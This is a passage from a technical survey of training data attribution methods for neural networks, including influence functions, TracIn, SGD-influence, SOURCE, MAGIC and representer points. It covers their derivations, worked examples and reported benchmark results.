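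Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) criticised this way of testing in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, although the sharpest curvature did rise with both. This is limited evidence against the original finding, because they computed influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer. That makes the problem much more like logistic regression, so the scores should work at any depth.

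Epifano and colleagues' other objections are stronger. In one example, two networks both had a rank correlation of about 0.85, but the predicted changes matched the measured ones in only one of them. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped about on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the minimum where the scores were computed. They also found poor agreement for the larger image networks, but they conclude that the tests are too flawed to show whether the scores are accurate.

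### Splitting the gap into five parts

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the disagreement comes from. They changed leave-one-out retraining into the influence calculation one step at a time, and measured how far each step moved the result:

1. Continue from the trained parameters instead of starting again from the original random ones (the warm-start gap).
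2. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters (the proximity gap).
3. Replace the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimise (the non-convergence gap).
4. Treat the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and the loss as quadratic in the outputs (the linearisation error).
5. Approximate the inverse with the stochastic recursion (the solver error).

They did this for 20 randomly chosen training examples per network. The size of a step is the distance between the outputs of the networks before and after the step, averaged over the training set. Outputs differ in scale between tasks, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

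| Network and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

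Almost all of the disagreement comes from the first three steps, which change the quantity being computed. The mathematical approximations, in the last two columns, add very little. The language model had the largest non-convergence gap, perhaps because it trained for only ten passes through the data.

Longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay shrank all five gaps. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues found. Removing many examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error, so the near-zero values in the table apply only when a single example is removed.

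### The problem that the damped formula solves

After the first three steps, what remains is a training problem that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Grosse and colleagues later used it to check their scores for large language models. Write $\theta^s$ for the trained parameters, whether or not they have converged, and $y_i(\theta)$ for the network's output on training example $i$. For the removal of an example $z$, the problem is

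$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\, y_i(\theta^s)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 \right\}$$

The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, which undoes some of what the network learned from it. The last term penalises any movement of the parameters away from $\theta^s$. The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training data, using the Bregman divergence. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output, this is

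$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, the correct answer $t$ is 10 and the trained network outputs 7. Moving the output to 8 gives $D = 2 - 4.5 + 3 = 0.5$. Moving it to 6 gives $D = 8 - 4.5 - 3 = 0.5$. The penalty is the same in both directions, even though 8 is closer to the correct answer. In effect, the trained network's own outputs have replaced the labels, so further training can't reduce the penalty, and any movement comes from removing $z$.

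The damped formula follows from the linearisation step. Write $\delta = \theta - \theta^s$ for the movement. If the outputs are linear in the parameters and the loss is quadratic in the outputs, the average of the divergences becomes $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The whole problem is then to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta - \tfrac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^\top\delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\delta^\top\delta$$

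Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

The influence function predicts exactly this movement for removing $z$, with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. The derivation doesn't require $\theta^s$ to be a minimum of the training loss.

Leave-one-out retraining, by contrast, keeps the original training loss $R$. If training stopped early, the gradient of $R$ at $\theta^s$ is not zero, so the same approximation would add a term $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla R(\theta^s)$ to $\delta$. This term is the effect of more training and would be there even if nothing had been removed. Retraining from scratch also doesn't start from $\theta^s$.

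Bae and colleagues compared the scores with all of these alternatives on a tenth of MNIST. Across five networks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in test loss ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 for retraining from scratch, and from 0.52 to 0.99 for the PBRF. The first range probably makes the scores look worse than they are, because the removed examples were random, so most had tiny effects, and each retraining from scratch was a single run. In most of their experiments, Basu and colleagues had tested only the most influential images, and their correlations also fell when they tried less influential ones.

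In a further experiment on the effect of the extra training, Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference between the results. This raised the rank correlations on four datasets, which had ranged from −0.14 to 0.57, to between 0.52 and 0.75. The PBRF's correlations were higher still, at 0.71 to 0.88.

They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and that this estimate is often good enough. For example, they gave a tenth of the training digits random labels and ranked every digit by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled digits. Influence functions do seem good enough for finding errors, but someone who wants to know what a model would do if it had never seen a document still needs to know the effect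 of retraining without it.

### What damping does

Damping is a numerical fix that, as the PBRF shows, also sets how far the network may move. Along a direction with curvature $c$, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by $1/(c+\lambda)$ instead of $1/c$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value in most of Bae and colleagues' experiments, damping changes this factor almost not at all for a curvature of 1, halves it from 1,000 to 500 for a curvature of 0.001, and cuts it from 100,000 to about 990 for a curvature of 0.00001. Damping therefore mostly stops movement along the flat directions and hardly affects the sharp ones.

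Stopping gradient descent early on a quadratic loss has a similar effect to damping, because the parameters move slowly in flat directions and don't get far. One can therefore think of a damped score as predicting the result of a short period of further training. A larger $\lambda$ makes the inverse easier to compute and the linearisation more accurate, but it moves the scores further from undamped retraining. Cutting the stochastic recursion short also adds some damping, so two people using the same $\lambda$ may get different scores.

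### Influence fades as training continues

If scores describe a short period of training, it should be possible to see them fail as training goes on. Schioppa and colleagues looked at two runs that differ only in a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on some training data. They proved that after $T$ steps of gradient descent the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

$$\|\theta_{\epsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\| \le C\,\epsilon\, S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right)$$

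Here $S$ is the sum of the learning rates (step sizes) so far, $C$ bounds how much the extra weight changes the gradients, and $A$ bounds how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. The influence function assumes that the distance stays proportional to $\epsilon$, with a factor that doesn't keep growing, but the exponential allows the distance to grow very fast.

This is only an upper limit, but Schioppa and colleagues found that the parameters of two real networks did move apart exponentially. They gave extra weight to 16 training points and continued training BERT, a language model, on a sentiment task and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The order of the data and all the random choices were identical between runs, so fixing the seed doesn't prevent the divergence.

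They then slightly reduced the weight of each of 32 training points in turn and followed the losses on 16 test points, repeating the experiment nine times. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon dropped to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily.

A few fine-tuning steps may still be enough to correct a wrong prediction. For each wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the desired answer, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. Their baseline used random examples with the same label as the wrong prediction. For BERT, the influential examples worked much better than the random ones. For the ResNet, they raised the success rate by only 2% on average and took 6% fewer steps.

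They also tried leaving the labels alone and training more on the examples that most opposed the wrong prediction. This worked for BERT but not for the ResNet, where only 54% of those examples had the right label. The relabelling method may well give wrong labels to correctly labelled examples, so its success shows that the examples it relabels are useful to change, but not that they caused the error.

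### Many runs instead of one

Nearly identical training runs can diverge, which makes influence hard to define as well as to estimate. If two runs on the same data can produce different models, "the model trained without this example" doesn't refer to any one model. The usual remedy is to average over runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging discards useful information. It treats each run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models and defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example in the training data. Comparing the means of the two distributions gives the expected leave-one-out effect. One can also compare their variances or compute the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to shift to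 turn it into the other.

Different measures of influence can pick out different examples. In a small curve-fitting problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction the most, but another point was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. Removing that second point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also identified MNIST digits that should change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

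They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the influence function is the long-training limit of unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the steps of an actual training run. The proof doesn't need a bowl-shaped loss. This result can be reconciled with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed, because their experiments compared individual pairs of runs, while the new result concerns a distribution over runs. Scores may be informative about the distribution even when they can't predict the outcome of a particular run.

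Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also use a distribution over models, but one that needs only a single trained network. They let the parameters wander randomly around their trained values, spending more time where the training loss is low:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\right)$$

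Along the way they record the loss on each training and test example. With a positive sign for helpful examples, the score is

$$\text{score}(z) = \text{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\, L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\big)$$

A training example is helpful if its loss tends to rise and fall together with the test loss. No Hessian appears, but its inverse is still there implicitly. In a bowl-shaped loss, the parameters wander further in flat directions than in sharp ones, and their covariance is $(nH+\gamma I)^{-1}$. If the movements are small, the score is then roughly

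$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta^s)^\top\left(H+\frac{\gamma}{n}I\right)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

which is the ordinary damped prediction for removing one example. When the loss isn't bowl-shaped, the covariance also picks up effects that the ordinary formula misses.

Kreer and colleagues report that the method predicts retraining results as well as the best influence functions. It works for any differentiable network and doesn't need the initial curvature computation that EK-FAC does. But each sample requires computing the losses on all the training and test examples being compared, so EK-FAC is more efficient when there are many queries. Sampling properly from such a distribution is known to be difficult for deep networks, and there is no rigorous way to choose $\gamma$. Changing $\gamma$, like changing the damping, changes what the score means.

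### Changing what an example teaches

The disagreement between influence scores and retraining matters in practice to anyone who wants to change a model by editing its data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on whether a language model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and either deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. As a control, they made the same changes to random examples. They retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the order of the data fixed.

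Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of deleting and doubling training examples, but these changes had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the selected responses worked in both directions and had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. Luo and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they studied refusal of harmful requests. The table gives one model's scores on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. Training on the unmodified data gave a score of 0.841.

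| Change | Top of ranking ("helpful") | Bottom of ranking ("harmful") | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the supposedly harmful ones raised it, but these differences are small and may be due to chance. Rewriting the helpful examples to comply had by far the largest effect, although on one of the other safety tests, rewriting random examples to comply did slightly more damage than rewriting the helpful ones. Rewriting the helpful examples as refusals lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

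Luo and colleagues point out that the success of rewriting doesn't confirm the influence function's predictions, because rewriting an example changes its gradient. A more modest explanation is that the scores find examples on the right topic. Many of the examples at both ends of the first ranking involved unanswerable questions, including some where the original response should have declined to answer but didn't.

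*Under the Influence* tests more directly whether high-scoring examples contain what the model learned from. The experimenters removed every sentence that had a particular grammatical feature, or stated a particular fact, from a training corpus. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without those sentences to confirm that the model had learned the feature or fact from them, then checked whether those sentences scored highly. The top-scored examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the feature or fact itself. How often they did depended on the setting, including model size and the Hessian approximation.

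## Scores that follow the training run

An influence function uses only the finished network. If the same photograph appears in the training data twice, once near the start of the run and once near the end, both copies get the same score. Another approach is to go back through the run, find the steps that used an example, and calculate how those steps affected the target. This approach doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

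### TracIn

TracIn is the simplest method of this kind. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an idealised run in which each step uses one training example. An example's score is the total fall in test loss over the steps that used it. The scores of all the examples add up to the fall in test loss over the whole run.

A step with learning rate $\eta_t$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. If the move is small, the test loss changes by roughly the test gradient times the move, so the fall in test loss is

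$$L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)-L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

TracIn adds up the right-hand side over every step that used $z$. Training on one example at a time would be far too slow, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, so in practice each step averages the gradients of a batch of $b$ examples. Each example then gets $1/b$ of its own product.

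As an example, a network has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and a learning rate of 0.1. The training example's gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the test gradient is $(3, -1)$. A gradient step on the training example lowers $u$ by 0.2 and $v$ by 0.1. The dot product of the two gradients is $6 - 1 = 5$, so multiplying by the learning rate, the test loss should fall by 0.5. Lowering $u$ accounts for a fall of 0.6, and lowering $v$ raises the test loss by 0.1.

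The approximation is good for single steps. Garima and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test digits and found a correlation of 0.978.

Using the formula at every step means saving or replaying the whole run. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints instead and assumes that training used each example once between one checkpoint and the next:

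$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t_i})^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})$$

This brings back the problem with the two photographs, because every example's score now includes every checkpoint, regardless of when training used the example. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement in a sense, since another run would use the data in a different order.

The scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. Late in training the loss flattens and the gradients become small, so a single checkpoint from the middle of a run matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one. When Garima and colleagues planted wrong labels in CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint found relatively more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th found more of the trucks. Combining several checkpoints put over 80% of the wrong labels in the top fifth of the ranking,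 whereas influence functions put less than half there. Both methods used only the network's last layer in this test.

TracIn attributes the fall in test loss during training to individual examples, which is different from estimating what the loss would have been without one of them. If the data contain two copies of an image, removing one may change almost nothing, but TracIn credits both. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage, and it is one when the goal is to find every example the model learned from. For predicting the effect of a removal, though, TracIn leaves out how later training steps can erase or amplify each change.

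### Carrying a removed update forward

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, include the later steps. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the plain form of training on batches described so far. Imagine two runs with the same starting parameters and the same batches, except that one run leaves out the gradient of $z$ at step $s$. Just after that step, the parameters of the two runs differ by

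$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

At each later step, both runs compute a gradient on the same batch, but at slightly different parameters. The two gradients therefore differ by about $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t\delta_t = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

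Repeating this up to the last step and multiplying by the final test gradient gives the score, which Hara and colleagues base on a quantity they call SGD-influence:

$$\text{score}(z,s) = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^\top (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

If several steps used the example, their scores add.

Suppose the loss in the two-parameter network has curvature 5 along $u$ and 0.1 along $v$ at every later step. Each step then multiplies the difference in $u$ by $1 - 0.1\times 5 = 0.5$ and the difference in $v$ by 0.99. To isolate the effect of timing, suppose also that neither gradient depends on when training uses the example.

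| Steps left after the example's use | Remaining difference in $(u, v)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.099) | 0.20 |
| 3 | (0.025, 0.097) | −0.02 |
| 10 | (0.0002, 0.090) | −0.09 |

TracIn would give 0.5 in every row. The example helps when it is used at the last step but slightly hurts when it is used ten steps earlier. In the earlier case, later batches pull $u$ back almost to where it would have been without the example, which undoes the helpful part of the update. The harmful change to $v$ remains because $v$ lies in a flat direction.

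Negative curvature makes the difference grow instead. With a curvature of −1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, so it is 2.6 times as large after ten steps and almost 14,000 times as large after a hundred. Real curvature changes as the parameters move, but this kind of growth is one way two nearly identical runs can end up far apart.

Hara and colleagues score the whole training set for one target in a single backward pass through the run. They start with the final test gradient and multiply by $(I-\eta_t H_t)$ at each step. At step $t$, the dot product of the resulting vector with the gradient of each example in the batch gives that example's score. But the pass needs the parameters from every step, which take up about 40 gigabytes for a network with a million parameters trained for 10,000 steps.

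Hara and colleagues checked the scores by repeating training without each of 200 examples in turn. They used tiny networks with two layers of eight units and compared the scores with the retraining results using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Tau averaged 0.75 on income records and 0.45 on both newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. Influence functions averaged 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 on the same datasets, although their heavy damping of 1.0 may have made them worse. For logistic regression, the new scores reached 0.93 to 0.95.

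For larger networks, they computed the scores by going back through only the last pass over the data. Removing the images with the most harmful scores improved accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 about as much as removing images chosen with scores from the whole run. But in the main version of this test, they removed the images only from the last pass and left the other 19 passes unchanged, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing an image from the start.

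### Early and late examples

Hara and colleagues estimate how much the test loss changes when one step of a particular run omits an example. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect the trajectory-specific leave-one-out. This measure suits language models, which often train on each text only once.

They also made it practical to answer many queries. The part of the score to the right of the test gradient doesn't depend on the test example, so one can compute it once and store it. Write $e_s(z)$ for this stored vector and $g_s(z)$ for the gradient of $z$ at step $s$. If one approximates each batch's Hessian by products of the gradients in it, and counts a batch's update as a sum rather than an average, then

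$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\, g_s(z) - \eta_s\sum_{t>s}\ \sum_{z'\in \text{batch } t}\big(g_t(z')^\top g_s(z)\big)\,e_t(z')$$

The program computes these vectors backwards from the last step. The formula starts with the example's own update and subtracts a term for each later example with a similar gradient. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, an early text about quantum computing loses influence if many more texts on the subject follow, because they could teach the model the same things.

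They computed these scores for Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Average influence on the final model was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then gradually rose again. The erasing of older updates could explain the rise at the end but not the peak at the start. That peak may occur because gradients are large and the network changes fast when it has learned almost nothing.

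To put the timing to use, Wang and colleagues compared training runs in which they chose better batches during different periods. Choosing batches only in the early and late periods, which together made up less than half of the run, worked about as well as choosing them throughout. Choosing them only in the first 4% gave about half of the improvement. They chose these batches by a simpler measure of gradient similarity, so the result supports the finding about timing but doesn't test the accuracy of individual scores.

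### Averaging the run in segments

SOURCE, the method by Bae and colleagues, avoids storing every step. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient, Hessian and learning rate stay constant within each. It also averages over the random order of the data, so it estimates an example's typical effect instead of its effect in one run.

Consider one segment of $K$ steps and a direction in which the loss has curvature $c$. On average, an example contributes $1/n$ of each step. An update made $k$ steps before the segment's last one survives with a factor of $(1-\eta c)^k$. Adding all the updates gives a geometric series, which multiplies the example's gradient by

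$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta c)^k = \frac{1-(1-\eta c)^K}{nc} \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\eta K c}}{c}$$

In sharp directions this is close to $1/(nc)$, as in the undamped influence function. In flat directions it levels off at $\eta K/n$, because the run was too short for the parameters to go further. Apart from the $1/n$, the damped factor $1/(c+\lambda)$ behaves almost the same way if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, $\lambda$ is 0.1. For a curvature of 0.001, SOURCE's factor is then 9.95, the damped factor is 9.90, and the undamped factor is 1,000. A damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the length of the run determines how much damping to use.

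When training is split into several segments, SOURCE multiplies an early contribution by $e^{-\eta K c}$ for each later segment. The contribution shrinks nearly to zero in directions where the curvature $c$ is large and stays nearly unchanged where it is small.

Bae and colleagues tested these methods on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS) with half of the data removed.

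| Method | LDS, one trained network | LDS, ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE, three segments | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The fast version of HYDRA tested here sets every later Hessian in the unrolled formula to zero, which assumes that later training steps don't change the effect of an update. Its low score suggests that those steps matter a lot, although HYDRA also differs from SOURCE in other ways.

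The advantage over influence functions should be greatest when training stops early, and the tests support this. After only three passes through data with many wrong labels, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well in a test with two training stages, which influence functions cannot separate. Bae and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by several angles, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and asked how the earlier digits had affected the final network.

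SOURCE with six checkpoints takes about six times as much computation as an influence function. A faster version, which averages the parameters within each segment, takes about three times as much computation as an influence function and had an LDS of 0.42 for one network. SOURCE assumes that curvature is constant within each segment, which may be a poor assumption when pretraining large language models, where the Hessian can change drastically. Using more segments would help but would take more computation.

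### Differentiating through every step

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the exact derivative of the target with respect to each training example's weight. They fix the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so that the final network depends only on these weights. They then work backwards through every training step, recomputing earlier states of the network as needed to save memory. If the target is a loss, the derivative needs its sign flipped to match the scores above.

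For a network trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 when predicting the effect of dropping a random 1% of the images, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. Its LDS was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, where the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects correctly, which the LDS doesn't measure. Its predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom dropped more of the data, up to 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes.

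These figures are not comparable with SOURCE's. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the random choices when they retrained, which removes the noise that lowers other LDS results, and they removed far less data. The earlier methods also aim to predict the average over many runs, so a test on one fixed run puts them at a disadvantage. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that the fixed run is often the right target, since people want to know why the model they have behaves as it does. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would instead predict the average over runs.

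For each test example, the method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Scoring 2,000 test images would therefore take as much computation as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs, whereas one influence-function calculation can serve many test images.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. The smoothness requirement probably explains how MAGIC can predict so well when other experiments found that nearly identical runs diverge. Ilyas and Engstrom could often fix a lack of smoothness by training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the data from those first steps, where Wang and colleagues found a peak in influence.

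### The optimiser and other sources of error

Most modern networks are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. These optimizers keep a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divide the first average by the square root of the second. A parameter whose gradients are usually around 0.01 therefore moves about as far per step as one whose gradients are usually around 1. The formula based on plain gradient descent would predict a move a hundred times smaller for the first parameter. Removing an example also changes both running averages, which affects later steps.

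Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this mismatch matters. Their corrected method, AdamW-influence, carries forward changes in both running averages as well as the parameters. It takes about three times as much computation and working memory as the plain version. For networks trained with AdamW, they compared both methods with the measured effects of removing single examples from single steps. The table gives the rank correlations.

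| Network | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small digit classifier | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

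When they trained the small digit classifier with plain gradient descent instead, at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the plain formula got 0.707 and the AdamW formula 0.047. So the better formula is the one that matches the optimizer used in training.

Some existing methods account for Adam, although Deng and colleagues describe existing methods as assuming plain gradient descent. MAGIC differentiates through Adam's running averages. SOURCE has a version for Adam, but it treats each parameter's scaling as fixed within a segment and so misses an example's effect on that scaling. Garima and colleagues noted that TracIn's formula should change with the optimiser.

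Even the matching formula does badly in some rows. Most of the remaining error comes from treating the effect of a removal as linear at each step. Rounding and other hardware effects added little error. Larger learning rates increase the error at each step, and longer runs accumulate more of these errors. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, doubling the number of training passages lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327.

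The highest correlations come from training that changes the parameters very little. The small digit classifier reached a correlation of 0.948 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but it trained for only 78 steps. Since AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most per step, no parameter can have moved much more than 0.0001. A high correlation in a network that has barely trained is weak evidence of how well the scores would do in a normal run.

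For choosing training data, looking a few steps ahead can work better than following the run to its end. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples during training by their predicted effect $K$ steps later. On MNIST, the best $K$ they tried was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. They also fine-tuned Llama on half of the candidate examples and measured its perplexity on a question-answering test, where lower is better. Looking two steps ahead gave 1.89 with the AdamW formula and 2.03 with the plain formula. Scoring the examples over a complete run and then retraining on the best half gave 1.96 with the AdamW formula and 2.15 with TracIn.

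## Last-layer features and the problem of magnitude

The scores described so far estimate how the trained model would differ if the training data or training steps had been different. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact result for a network's last layer. Under two conditions, the network's output on a test example is a sum with one term for each training example. The formula also shows why many gradient-based methods rank the same few training examples highest for very different test examples.

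### The output as a sum over training points

A classifier's last layer takes a list of numbers, the feature vector $f$, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$ to get one score per class. The softmax function then turns these class scores into probabilities. The first condition is that training penalises large weights in the last layer, so that it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i) + \lambda\|W\|^2, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

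The second condition is that training has reached a stationary point, where the slope is zero in every direction. Write $r_i$ for the derivative of the loss on $z_i$ with respect to the class scores. The gradient of that loss with respect to $W$ is $r_i f_i^\top$, so at a stationary point

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i f_i^\top + 2\lambda W = 0$$

Solving for $W$ and multiplying by the test example's features gives

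$$W f_{\text{test}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \left(f_i^\top f_{\text{test}}\right), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{r_i}{2\lambda n}$$

Each term in the sum is a representer value. A positive value for a class means the training point raises the test example's score for that class.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the residual $r_i$ is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the network assigns 90% probability to "cat" for a training photo of a cat, the residual for "cat" is −0.1, so the photo's weight for "cat" is positive. Its weight for every other class is negative or zero. In many networks the features are never negative, so their inner products can't be negative either. Every training cat then supports "cat" and every other image opposes it. Koh and Liang saw the same pattern in raw pixels when they left out the inverse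 Hessian. When the features are never negative, representer values could never identify a dog photo that helps the network recognise a fish.

The proof uses only the gradient of the last layer, so the earlier layers don't need to have converged. But the last layer must be very close to a stationary point, and ordinary training usually stops short of one. Yeh and colleagues therefore finish training with a more precise optimiser, which they can apply to the last layer alone.

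The sum equals the output exactly, but it doesn't predict how the output would change if a point were removed. Retraining without that point would change the residuals of all the other points, and therefore their weights in the sum.

### Refitting a network and testing the values

Many existing networks don't meet the two conditions. For these, Yeh and colleagues keep the features fixed and refit the last layer with the penalty, using the network's own output probabilities as the targets. The refit took less than a minute for an image network trained on CIFAR-10. The probabilities computed from the sums had a correlation of almost 1 with the original ones, but this was a fairly easy test because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

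After refitting, $r_i$ is the difference between the refitted network's probabilities and the original network's. The training label now affects $r_i$ only through the original network. The values therefore explain a close copy of the original network, and are less informative about how the training labels shaped the original.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether the weights $\alpha_i$ could help find label errors. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photos and trained a logistic regression, which reached only 55% accuracy. They then simulated a person checking the photos with the largest weights first. This found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and retraining on the corrected data gave higher accuracy. The ranking used only the size of the residuals, without any test photo.

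A second experiment used a network that recognises animals. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test photos of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photos were among those that counted most strongly against "antelope". Each of the four showed an antelope with another animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and was labelled as the other animal. These labels plausibly explain the mistakes, although nobody retrained the network without the four photos to confirm it.

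Representer values are also quick to compute. On CIFAR-10, scoring all the training images for one test image took 0.1 seconds after a refit of about 7 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. That comparison dates from 2018, and newer methods for computing influence functions have narrowed the gap.

The main objection to representer values is that they treat the earlier layers as fixed. If a training photo taught those layers to detect stripes, its value would not reflect this. Schioppa and colleagues found that using only the last few layers made their scores much worse. They also point to earlier work by Feldman and Zhang in which one layer gave different influence estimates from the whole network. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found that removing the training images with the highest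 representer values made a network misclassify a test image less often than removing random images did.

### Two kinds of magnitude

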